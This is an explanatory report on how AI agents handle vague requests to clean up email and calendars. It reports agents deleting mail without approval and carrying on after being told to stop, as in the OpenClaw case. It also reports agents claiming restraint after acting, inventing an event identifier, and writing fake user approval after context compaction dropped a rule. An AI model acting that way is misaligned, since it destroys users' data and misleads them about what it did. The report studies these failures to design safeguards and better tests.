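| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2% | 33.3% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 19.2% | 22.0% |

The average paired accuracy for ambiguous actions is about 39%. The last column averages about 48%, so a typical model that could do the clear task still went ahead with the ambiguous one slightly more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first overall but well down the list here, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to how it would handle "clean up my Gmail".

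The order of the models deserves little weight because each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a single pair can move a score by about three points, and each model ran each task once. When Liu and colleagues repeated the tasks three times for two of the models, the overall scores moved by about three points or less, but individual tasks switched between pass and fail. The low scores across all the models are more reliable than any difference between them.

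Agents did better when the environment contained an explicit warning. Paired accuracy averaged about 56% in another category, which covers risks that appear partway through a job. In one example, a user asks for a cleanup of a temporary folder whose files are tagged "CRITICAL – DO NOT DELETE". This better result may not carry over to mailboxes, where a lease or a set of recovery codes seldom has such a tag.

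The models showed no clear difference in restraint between tasks that involved a change, where they abstained correctly on 58.5%, and tasks that only requested information, where they did so on 61.8%. Together with the blast-radius result from Ji and colleagues, this suggests that agents don't become much more cautious merely because a mistake would be serious, although the two groups tested the idea in quite different ways.

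### Acting first and claiming restraint afterwards

An agent can take the critical action and then tell the user it held back. Liu and colleagues call this "post-hoc abstention". In one of their tasks, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction, which left the user without a flight.

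When agents should have abstained, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs, went ahead without raising a problem in 19.7%, and avoided the action but neither said they were declining nor asked for anything in 17.8%. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, they acted and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this most often, in 10.1% and 8.6% of the runs where the task involved a change.

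Acting first and asking for confirmation afterward is an unpleasant failure in a mailbox, even if it's rare. Suppose an agent moves 2,000 messages to the trash and then writes, "I wasn't sure which messages you wanted to keep, so please confirm before I delete anything." The user would reasonably think that nothing had happened yet, and might wait a month before replying. By then, Gmail would have permanently deleted the messages.

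In other runs, the agent saw evidence that it should stop but carried on. Some reasons to stop emerge only during the work, and in 74% of failures involving such reasons, the relevant detail had already appeared in a tool's output. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the contents anyway. Showing an agent more of the mailbox before it acts may therefore help less than hoped.

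### What users report

Two studies from autumn 2026 collected accounts of what went wrong for real users, whereas benchmarks test agents on tasks that researchers made up.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They read a sample by hand to draw up categories of failure, used a language model to look for any they had missed, and then had the model label all the posts. The model identified 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts. In 7.5% of the instances the agent had acted outside the scope of the task, and in 4.2% it had done something consequential or hard to reverse without asking. Complaints that an agent had asked too much were less common, at 1.2%.

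These percentages are not failure rates, because the collection has no count of the tasks that went well. People also tend to post about events that annoyed or alarmed them. The sample leans heavily towards programming. Mittal and colleagues looked for communities about other uses, including administrative work, and found them tiny and mostly inactive.

In a follow-up, 73 experienced users each read about five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement), which is direct evidence that the Reddit counts are misleading. For example, excessive flattery made up 1.3% of the Reddit instances, but 13 of the 16 participants who rated it had experienced it.

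Participants classed acting without permission as a serious failure that is hard to notice. This makes reports especially hard to collect for email, because someone whose agent archives an unread message from the bank may not discover it for months and may never connect it with the cleanup.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, drew incidents from two public databases of AI incidents that rely mainly on press reports. They searched by product name, by the databases' "agentic" tag, and for "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, and they kept 695 after checking each against its sources. In a sample of 280 records that their search had not selected, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, so it is probably missing a fair number of relevant incidents.

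The largest of their 12 categories, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked. The category is broad enough to include an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Another case is more like a bulk cleanup gone wrong. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

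Two incidents that Wang and colleagues put in other categories are much closer to this subject. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In the other, an agent running on OpenClaw deleted more than 200 messages from a Gmail inbox while its owner was trying to stop it. These cases show that a cleanup can go badly wrong outside a laboratory. But we can't work out from them how many cleanups go well, because they reflect what the press and the databases recorded, as Wang and colleagues say of their own counts.

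### Does training reward guessing?

Developers often train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is why agents guess instead of stopping, because the reward favours agents that act over agents that hold back.

Training could teach a model to guess if it gives one point for a completed task and nothing for any other ending. A guess that is right one time in ten earns 0.1 points on average, while a run that ends in a question earns none, so the model learns to guess even when it is very likely to be wrong. If the developer also took away a point for every wrong action, guessing would raise the average score only when it was right more than half the time. Asking could also earn points if the training included a simulated user who answered questions, so that the model could still finish the task.

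Some of the evidence is consistent with developers rewarding completion and paying less attention to restraint. Liu and colleagues found that a model that passed the clear version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain on the other version. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models also got better at acting and worse at abstaining between generations.

Newer Claude and Gemini models, however, abstained more accurately than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, so models can get better at tasks without losing restraint. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in one harness as in another, so training alone can't explain how often a model asks.

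Neither group examined how developers had trained these models, and neither trained a model to test the idea, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. To test it properly, researchers would train the same model twice, once with a reward for completion alone and once with a penalty for unsupported actions, and compare how often each version guessed.

### From servers to mailboxes

In both benchmarks, agents often act on requests they should question, but neither benchmark measures how likely a Gmail cleanup is to go wrong. UnderSpecBench contains no email. The other benchmark's ambiguous-action score covers a mix of applications and counts a refusal as a success, though a user who asked for an inbox cleanup probably would not.

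A guess is also harder to classify as right or wrong when a task covers many items. In UnderSpecBench, an agent that guesses usually hits or misses one object, but an agent guessing about a mailbox will nearly always be partly right, like the one that trashed everything old in the invented mailbox. A benchmark that scores each run only as pass or fail would record one overstep for that agent, the same as for an agent that trashed one message too many.

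In some ways, the benchmarks seem to overstate the problem for ordinary products. Ji and colleagues turned off every confirmation prompt, whereas the main assistants require approval for at least some actions. Liu and colleagues started each run with an empty history, but an assistant that has worked with the same person for months may have saved what that person means by cleaning up. The benchmarks also seem to understate the problem in other ways, because each task in the second benchmark involves a modest set of tools and data that nobody else changes during the run, while a real mailbox is larger, messier and still receiving mail.

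The figures also vary considerably between tests of similar models. In UnderSpecBench, DeepSeek-V4 almost never asked a question, while Haiku 4.5 asked in around 40% of runs. On ambiguous actions in the second benchmark, Haiku and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same paired accuracy, 43.3%. The two benchmarks used different tasks and, for DeepSeek, different harnesses and possibly different versions of the model. AuthorizationBench differs from both in its tasks and in how it defines going too far. Choosing one of these numbers as the rate for mailboxes would be more or less arbitrary.

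The models date from May 2026 or earlier, with the newest from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover later ones. The earlier trend doesn't help predict how those later models behave, because restraint improved in some model families and declined in others. Someone choosing an assistant today would need a test of that model in the product's harness, with the approval settings they plan to use.

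## What is different about calendar requests?

An agent told to "clear my Friday" has far less searching to do than one told to clean up an inbox, because the date identifies the events and most people have only a handful on a Friday. The risk comes from other attendees and recurring meetings, because deleting a single entry can cancel months of meetings for everyone invited.

Suppose a user who makes this request has six events on Friday:

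- a planning meeting and a project review, both weekly series that the user organises, with eight guests each
- a call that a client organised
- a department meeting that the user's manager organised
- a dentist appointment and a block of time for writing, neither with any guests

Each series has had 10 meetings and has 20 left, including this Friday's. Nobody is a guest in both series, and neither the client nor the manager is a guest in either.

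### Readings of "clear my Friday"

The user might want the agent to remove the meetings, move them to other days or shorten them. The user might also want it to mark the day as busy so that nobody adds anything else, or only to report what is keeping the day from being free. The effects of most of these actions depend on who organised the meeting.

| Reading | Meeting the user organised | Meeting someone else organised |
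|---|---|---|
| Report conflicts | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Mark the day as busy | The meeting stays | The meeting stays |
| Cancel or decline | All the guests lose the meeting | The meeting goes ahead without the user |
| Move or shorten | The guests receive the new time | The user can only propose a new time |

Removing everything is a poor default. Deleting a dentist appointment from the calendar, for example, doesn't cancel it with the dentist, so the user may forget to go and still get a bill. The appointment may even be the reason the user wants the rest of the day clear.

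"Sort out my calendar" doesn't specify a date. It could mean resolving double bookings, grouping scattered meetings, or deleting recurring meetings that nobody attends any more. A calendar records who accepted an invitation, which is weak evidence of who turns up.

### What the calendar doesn't record

To move meetings sensibly, an agent has to know which ones are hard to rearrange, and their calendar entries may not show this. A client call may have taken six weeks to set up, but its entry has the same fields as a project review's.

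*CalBench* (2026), a test in which several agents with separate calendars schedule new meetings together, includes facts of this kind. Some commitments can't move at all. Moving an existing meeting carries a penalty of 1 point for each participant's calendar, so moving this Friday's planning meeting would carry a penalty of 9, counting the user's own calendar. Some personal errands have such a high penalty that moving a meeting is the better choice. The agents see a label for each event in their own calendar but not its penalty tier. A real calendar has no assigned penalties, and the number of guests is a poor substitute because one client can be harder to reschedule than eight colleagues.

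An agent could instead learn from how the user resolved earlier conflicts. *PEARL* (2026) tests this with CalConflictBench, a benchmark of artificial calendars in which an agent resolves a series of conflicts and has to work out the user's preferences along the way. Current models had high error rates. The paper attributes this to their weakness at inferring, retaining and refining preferences over many decisions, and proposes using reinforcement learning to train agents to do this better. If that is right, today's assistants would benefit less than a human secretary from months of experience with a user's calendar.

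### Organisers and guests

Two internet standards set out how calendar programs exchange events. *Internet Calendaring and Scheduling Core Object Specification (iCalendar)* (Desruisseaux, 2009; RFC 5545) defines the format of events, including how they repeat. *iTIP* (Daboo, 2009; RFC 5546) defines the messages that programs send each other about events. Under iTIP, only the organiser can cancel an event, and the organiser's program must send a CANCEL message to every affected attendee. An attendee can accept or decline with a REPLY, or suggest a different time with a COUNTER, which the organiser can reject.

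Google Calendar makes the same distinction. According to Google's *Delete an event*, when the creator deletes an event, it disappears from every guest's calendar. When a guest removes an event, it disappears only from that guest's calendar, and Calendar notifies the organiser that the guest has declined. An agent that deletes all six Friday events therefore cancels two meetings and declines two others, although it performs the same operation each time.

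Microsoft Graph has two overlapping operations, "delete" and "cancel". According to Microsoft's *Delete event*, "delete" removes an event from the user's calendar and, if the user organised the meeting, also sends the attendees a cancellation. If an attendee tries "cancel", Microsoft returns an error explaining that only an organiser can cancel a meeting. An agent that wrongly believes the user is the organiser would therefore learn of its mistake when it tried "cancel". But an agent that wrongly believes the user is only an attendee could use "delete" to tidy the user's own calendar and accidentally cancel the planning meeting for eight other people.

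### This Friday or every Friday

A CANCEL message can cover one meeting in a series, that meeting and all later ones, or the whole series. The sender identifies a single meeting with the `RECURRENCE-ID` field, and can add the value `THISANDFUTURE` to include all later ones. If the message has no `RECURRENCE-ID`, it cancels the whole series, much as a mailbox search with no search term matches every message.

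Agents usually leave the writing of these messages to the calendar service, but they can make a similar mistake there. Google's *Recurring events* explains that a series and each of its meetings have separate identifiers. By default, a program that lists a calendar's events receives the series as a single item, without its ordinary weekly meetings. If the agent deletes that item, it deletes every meeting in the series. Turning on the `singleEvents` parameter returns the individual meetings instead, though each one's record still contains the series identifier in its `recurringEventId` field.

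The record also has a field for the meeting's original time in the series, which doesn't change if someone moves the meeting. An agent that selected Friday's meetings by that field would miss one that the user had moved from Thursday to Friday.

Programs handle changes "from this date on" less reliably. IETF's *iCalendar series* (2021), a draft from the body that publishes the standards, describes support for `THISANDFUTURE` as poor and says that some programs split the series in two instead. Google's programming interface works this way, so to move the planning meeting to Mondays from this week on, an agent has to end the original series before Friday and then create a second series on the new day. If the second request fails and the agent doesn't notice, the remaining 20 meetings are gone. Guests who use other calendar software may also see something different. CalConnect's *iTIP*, a guide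 for developers, warns that calendar programs often handle complex cases such as recurring events inconsistently.

The middle option, "This and following events", is also the hardest to undo in Google Calendar, because the deleted meetings skip the trash and Google can't restore them. Other deleted events normally stay in the trash for 30 days, and a whole series appears there as one row that the user can restore. Even after a restoration, the guests have to reply to the invitation again, and someone else may have booked the room.

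Calendar changes can also affect connected services. In *Cancellation errors and unwanted meeting invites* (2021), a Zoom customer complains that more than 10 meetings were cancelled without warning. A Zoom employee suggests that the likely cause was deleting an extra entry from a linked Google or Outlook calendar, which can cancel the entire Zoom meeting. No AI agent was involved, but an agent tidying up duplicate entries could cancel meetings in the same way.

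### Counting the six events

The table gives the results of five ways to handle the example. The last column counts each upcoming meeting once for every guest who loses it, so a cancelled meeting with eight guests counts as eight.

| What the agent does | Entries removed from the user's calendar | Other people affected | Coming meetings lost, added up over guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the six events | 0 | 0 | 0 |
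| Declines the two invitations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clears this Friday only | 6 | 18 | 16 |
| Clears this Friday and ends both series from that date | 44 | 18 | 320 |
| Clears this Friday and deletes both series entirely | 64 | 18 | 320 |

The same number of people are affected in each of the last three rows, so a warning that a change "affects 18 people" wouldn't show the user whether they will miss one meeting or twenty. The change in the last row also removes 20 past meetings, along with any notes the user kept in them.

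The natural reading is to clear only this Friday, but even that cancels a meeting for 16 guests. This would be serious overreach if the user had only wanted to stop new meetings from appearing. By comparison, archiving the wrong newsletters inconveniences only the mailbox owner.

### Notices to guests

When a person deletes an event with guests in Google Calendar, the program prompts them to choose whether to email the guests a cancellation, according to *Retracting/Deleting an Event in Google Calendar*, GRCC's guide for college staff and students. Software that deletes the event directly has to make this choice through a setting. According to Google's *Events*, that setting is now `sendUpdates`, which replaces an older one. The older setting is off by default, although Google warns that some emails may be sent anyway.

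Okta's *Delete Event* documents an automation tool for Google Calendar that can notify all guests, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody. The user must specify whether to delete one event, that event and the following ones, or the whole series, but the choice about notices is optional. An agent's calendar tool could usefully require the scope of a deletion too, since the model would then have to choose it explicitly.

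An agent can make a calendar mistake worse either by emailing the guests or by not emailing them. If it sends no email, the planning meeting vanishes from eight calendars, and a guest who remembers the time may turn up to an empty room. An email tells the guests at once, but the agent can't take it back. The Gemini app has an Undo button for calendar changes, but Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* says the app can't undo an email already sent to guests about a modified event.

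When an organiser deletes a meeting in Outlook, Outlook automatically sends a cancellation to the attendees, and Microsoft's description of the delete call includes no setting to prevent this. The separate "cancel" operation also lets the organiser add a comment for all the attendees. In Microsoft's example, the comment says the meeting is cancelled because of an all-hands meeting. A user who says only "clear my Friday" has given no reason, so an agent that filled in the comment would have to make one up and send it in the user's name.

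### When marking the day as busy does more

Blocking out Friday can trigger other calendar actions, even though it sounds like the cautious choice. Google's *Class EventOutOfOfficeProperties* describes a setting on out-of-office entries with one value that declines no conflicting invitations and another that declines all of them. With the second value, an agent that created a single out-of-office entry for Friday would also decline the client call and the department meeting.

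According to Microsoft, when someone sets up automatic replies in Outlook on the web, it finds the events that fall during the absence and offers to decline or cancel them. Brooklyn College's *Setting automatic replies in M365?* shows separate options for blocking the calendar, declining new invitations, and declining and cancelling existing meetings. Someone who asks an agent to "mark me as away on Friday" has clearly asked it to block the calendar but has not mentioned declining invitations or cancelling meetings.

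Even changing how an event appears can send an update to other people. Microsoft describes a common mistake in which someone sends colleagues a calendar entry about their time off, then changes its status from "Free" to "Out of office". Outlook sends the change to everyone who received the original entry.

### Incidents and tests

There is less public evidence of agents mishandling calendars than email. The two most detailed accounts from 2026 concern events that agents added or changed incorrectly. Neither describes an agent wrongly cancelling many events at once, though that could easily have happened without anyone publishing it.

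In *My 24 Hours with Clawdbot (aka Moltbot)*, published in January, Vo (2026) described giving an open-source agent write access to a shared family calendar. She asked it to add basketball games and recurring piano practices. The agent reported success, but every event was a day off because it had worked out the weekdays itself instead of using the ones the calendar service supplied. Its tool couldn't create recurring events, so the agent added many separate appointments, and it recreated some while Vo was deleting them.

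*An Agentic Tale* (Lhotka, March 2026) tells a similar story in the voice of Lhotka's agent. When asked to correct the time of a roundtable, the agent claimed to have done so and made up an event identifier without calling the calendar tool. It then tried to create the event at 4 pm and ended up with four entries at 11 am. The tool was ignoring the time zone and reporting success each time, and the user later put most of the blame on that bug.

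Both agents had fairly clear instructions and failed in carrying them out, so these cases are little evidence of how an agent would interpret "clear my Friday". Reading a calendar can also go wrong. In an undated forum thread titled *Claude*, a user asked for the rest of the day's events through a connector to the BusyCal app, and the answer had wrong times and left out events. An agent that only reports conflicts can therefore still mislead the user about which meetings clash.

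The closest report to a wrongful cancellation is an undated post on Apple's support forum, *How do I prevent siri/calendar from cancelling events*, in which a user says Siri was marking events as cancelled by mistake. It is one unverified complaint, and nothing in it indicates that a language model was responsible.

Calendar tests for agents often involve adding events. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) has 19 tasks, including one to schedule a design review and another to find a free hour and book it. One of its vaguer requests is "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", which an agent can satisfy without changing the calendar.

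*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) deals more directly with moving meetings. Its agents write down lessons from failed tasks for use in later ones. One agent, asked to reschedule an event, created a new event but left the old one in place. This failure led to a "safe reschedule" procedure, and an agent that later followed it created a replacement with no attendees and then deleted the original. This works for the block of writing time, but for the planning meeting it would cancel the event for eight guests and invite none of them to the new one. The method in Daboo's standard instead keeps the event's identifier and sends the new time to the existing guests.

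## Why can an agent pass on a test mailbox and fail on a real one?

A cautious user may try an agent on a small or unimportant mailbox before giving it the real one. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, did so for weeks without trouble. When she let the agent work on her real mailbox in February 2026, it trashed and archived hundreds of messages while she was ordering it to stop. A trial can miss a fault either because the real mailbox holds far more mail than the test one or because some of the real mail matters.

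### Yue's instruction and what the agent did

Yue ran her agent on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave it the new job. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her asking the agent to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, and adding "don't action until I tell you to". The article calls the job a routine cleanup, but her request clearly required the agent to wait for her permission, and it acted without it.

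The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* quotes a screenshot in which the agent announces a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on its "keep list". Yue posted about the incident on 23 February, so the cutoff probably spared little more than the last week's mail. If the agent hadn't finished reading the mailbox, the rule also covered messages it had never read. Yue told it not to go ahead, but it did anyway, and she stopped it by killing the processes on her Mac mini.

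All of this rests on Yue's own account. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a thread on X with screenshots of her pleading with the agent, and the other news reports draw on the same posts. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agents deleted the entire inbox, while the agent told Yue it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

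### How compaction drops a rule

Yue blamed compaction, which shortens an agent's earlier context into a summary when the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) fills up. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

OpenClaw's *Compaction*, in a version from after the incident, describes the procedure:

1. As the session nears the limit, OpenClaw has a model summarise the older turns. Unless the user chooses another model, the agent's own model does this.
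2. OpenClaw saves the summary and keeps the most recent messages word for word.
3. From the next turn on, the model receives the summary and the recent messages in place of the full conversation.

The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. *Compaction*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the same arrangement in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. OpenClaw compacts conversations automatically and, by default, without telling the user.

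People tend to state a rule such as "don't act until I tell you to" at the start of a job. By the time the context window fills, the rule is among the oldest text in it, and the recent messages are mostly emails and tool results. Once the older text is summarized, the rule stays in the context only if the summary repeats it.

The goal is more likely to survive compaction than a rule against acting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that compaction favours whatever the agent needs to continue the task, such as its objective, progress and next steps. The agent can also infer the goal from the half-finished work, since a list of 300 candidates for deletion implies that somebody wants mail deleted. Obeying a rule against acting leaves no comparable evidence of the rule.

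Whether any of this happens depends on the amount of mail. At an assumed 150 tokens per message, a test mailbox of 200 messages comes to 30,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current model's window. The invented mailbox of 12,000 messages comes to 1.8 million tokens, too many even for a million-token window. The assumption is on the low side, because the emails Wang and colleagues used in an experiment averaged about 340 tokens.

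The more carefully an agent reads a large mailbox, the more likely it is to fill its context window and lose the instructions it started with. An agent that selects mail by search query and reads almost none of it may never fill the window.

### Re-enacting the case with 460 emails

Wang and colleagues tested Yue's explanation by recreating the situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a simulated inbox of 460 emails and told it to review them all and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user approved. The delete tool had no separate approval step, so this instruction was the only safeguard against unapproved deletions. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not approve any deletions.

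The researchers ran the job up to compaction 20 times and continued from each of the 20 summaries in five ways, for 100 sessions. The agent deleted no mail before compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30 sessions. The rule was still in the summary in only 25 sessions. That works out to deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). In one example, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

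A second set of 100 sessions began with the same summaries, but the first message after compaction repeated the rule. The agent still deleted mail in 13 of them. In one, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Having the rule in the context helps a good deal but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. A harness that blocks deletion until the user approves works even if the summary omits the rule or the model doesn't follow it.

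The experiment used a single model, and its 100 sessions are not fully independent because they share 20 summaries. The "0 out of 100" failures before compaction are effectively 0 out of 20, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the rise after compaction.

### Why more mail makes the loss likelier

A longer conversation doesn't get a much longer summary. In one of the setups that Wang and colleagues tested, the average summary was 533 tokens for a conversation of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000. The summary of the longer conversation therefore has to fit a single sentence about waiting for approval, along with ten times as much other material, into almost the same space. In conversations between users and a tool-using agent, summaries kept up to about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the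 conversations grew.

The position of the rule matters as well. In the same setup, with conversations of 100,000 tokens, the summary kept a rule 36% of the time when it came in the user's first message, 57% when it came in the middle and 80% when it came in the last. Emphasis helped somewhat. When the researchers introduced a rule with "This is an important constraint", retention rose from 24% to 38%. (They had inserted these rules into existing conversations that were about other things, which may make them easier to overlook than a rule about the task in hand.)

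In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks in which an early rule forbade a later request, such as an email to somebody outside the company. No model broke the rule when it could see the full conversation. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen set a tight limit on the length of the summaries, which raises the figure. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

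Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules an organisation had chosen, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for acts that models tend to refuse anyway, such as reading out a secret key. Trashing old mail is an ordinary task for an agent, so once the user's rule disappears, the model has no other reason to refuse.

An agent's behaviour can also depend on which model writes its summaries. On the five tasks with organisational rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is wide. The result of a successful trial may therefore not hold if the user later switches OpenClaw's summaries to a cheaper model.

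More capable models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on programming and research tasks long enough to force compaction. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

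For the two models with the largest windows, task scores barely changed no matter how early the software compacted the context. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading the files it has written, while a rule may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, labels and archived messages in a mailbox preserve the agent's progress, but nothing there records that it was supposed to wait. Someone who judges a trial by how tidy the inbox looks would not notice that the agent had lost that instruction.

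Wang et al. and Chen both propose keeping the user's rules outside the summary. In Wang et al.'s version, a small model reads each user message, copies any lasting rule into a separate list, and appends the list after every compaction. This kept more than 90% of the rules, while ordinary compaction kept 17% on average. In Chen's version, the harness puts the rules back word for word, and violations in the main test returned to zero.

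### Weighing Yue's explanation

The re-enactment makes Yue's account plausible, because nearly the same wording led to unapproved deletions when the mailbox was too large for the context window and nothing else was unusual. It doesn't prove that this is what happened to her, and she had doubts too. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed some.

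A leftover instruction of that kind would presumably have been present during the weeks of testing too, so it can't explain on its own why the agent failed only on the real mailbox. But once the rule was gone, the instruction could have led the agent to act. The archiving job that was already running is another possible cause. The agent had permission to archive mail in the other accounts, and a summary that merged the two jobs might have extended that permission to the new inbox.

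Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop, since the loss of an earlier instruction wouldn't have affected them. OpenClaw may have delivered those messages only after a batch of tool calls had finished, but nothing in the published accounts confirms or rules this out.

The agent's apology hardly favours either explanation, though it seems to contradict Yue's. Afterwards, she reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act without approval, and asked whether it remembered. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". Because her question restated the rule, the agent could have given the same answer whether or not the rule had been in its context when it started deleting. A model writes such a reply from the text currently in its context and has no separate record of what an earlier context contained.

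The summary would be much better evidence. According to OpenClaw's documentation, summaries are saved in the session transcript, so this one may still be on Yue's Mac mini, though none of the news reports quotes it. Examining it would be close to what Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, asked for when she discussed the case at a trade fair in Barcelona. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she wants an end-to-end audit that reveals what went wrong and who is responsible.

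The agent also promised that it wouldn't happen again and wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware notes that this file's contents survive compaction, so compaction should no longer make the agent forget the rule. But the 13 sessions in which an agent deleted mail straight after a reminder suggest that the agent promised too much.

If Yue is right, compaction turned a clear request into an underspecified one by removing the rule. The agent still had a large inbox, a list of candidates and a general idea that the user wanted less mail, which is about as much as "clean up my inbox" would have given it.

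### What 200 messages can reveal

A small trial can also miss mistakes when the agent forgets nothing, because the messages that matter are rare. The invented mailbox has 9,400 old messages, and its owner needs 60 of them. Suppose the owner copies 200 old messages, chosen at random, into a test mailbox. On average, the sample contains 1.3 of the needed messages. There is about a 27% chance that it contains none, and then an agent that trashed all 200 would appear to have made no mistakes.

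A trial can miss the fault even if its sample includes a needed message. If an agent would lose 12 of the 60 needed messages in a full cleanup, the trial reveals this only if the sample includes at least one of those 12.

| Old messages in the trial | Chance that none of the 60 needed messages is included | Chance that none of the 12 the agent would lose is included |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27% | 77% |
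| 500 | 4% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 2,000 | Under 0.1% | 6% |

About three in four trials of this agent on 200 messages would show no losses. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the owner would need a sample of about 2,100 messages and would have to check every decision in it.

Test mailboxes are worse than random samples of real mail because people choose mailboxes in which nothing matters. Even a large one contains no messages that anyone needs, so an agent that trashed everything would pass every time.

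Yue's trial usefully checked whether the agent waited for approval, and the agent evidently did. A mailbox full of junk is good enough for that check, as long as there is enough junk to fill the context window.

### Trust after weeks of success

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the workflow had been working on her "toy inbox" for weeks. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes the tool as gaining her trust on small tasks. Those weeks of success were weak evidence because each run repeated the same easy test. If the fault appears only after compaction, an agent that never reaches compaction could run for a year without showing it.

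Siegler had better reason to trust his agents, because they worked on mail he cared about and he trusts them only to pick out messages. In Goldman's article, Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, similarly recommends delegating some tasks fully, giving others a quick review and keeping the rest for people. Under that approach, a month of good deletion suggestions is a reason to trust an agent's suggestions, but whether to let it delete messages is a separate decision.

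Agents also do better in small trials for a more familiar reason, which is that fewer steps leave fewer chances for error. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the whole task fail, the agent finishes 3 steps correctly 86% of the time and 20 steps only 36% of the time. A tester who gradually added mail would notice that decline, but compaction can cause a failure with less warning. With a limit of 100,000 tokens and 150 tokens per message, an agent might behave perfectly on 600 messages and lose its instructions on 700.

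### A better trial

Wang and colleagues used a mailbox large enough to trigger compaction and repeated their runs, both of which a better trial needs. Their experiment exposed a fault that a small mailbox would have hidden. The case for the other measures below rests on arithmetic and how the tools work.

A read-only run lets the agent search and read the real mailbox but not change it. The agent lists what it would archive or delete, and the owner checks the list. This tests the agent's choices on real mail without putting the mail at risk. But an agent without a delete tool can't show whether it would have waited for approval before deleting. Chen's experiment avoided this problem by recording the agents' tool calls without carrying them out, and a developer could do the same for a mailbox with a stand-in delete tool that only logs each call.

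Because important messages are rare, a tester can plant some in the mailbox. If the agent misjudges one needed message in five, planting 14 gives a 96% chance of catching at least one mistake and takes far less work than checking 2,100 random messages. The planted messages have to be as dull as the real ones, such as an unread automated notice that happens to contain recovery codes. An email titled "IMPORTANT: my lease" would make the test too easy. The owner can also look up a dozen real messages that must survive and check whether any of them is on the agent's list.

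A full-volume test has to run past at least one compaction. In OpenClaw, the `/status` command shows how many compactions have occurred, so a user can check whether the test got that far. The `/compact` command forces one immediately, so a user can test a rule on a small mailbox. This test is easier to pass than a full-volume one, because summaries of short conversations keep more of the rules.

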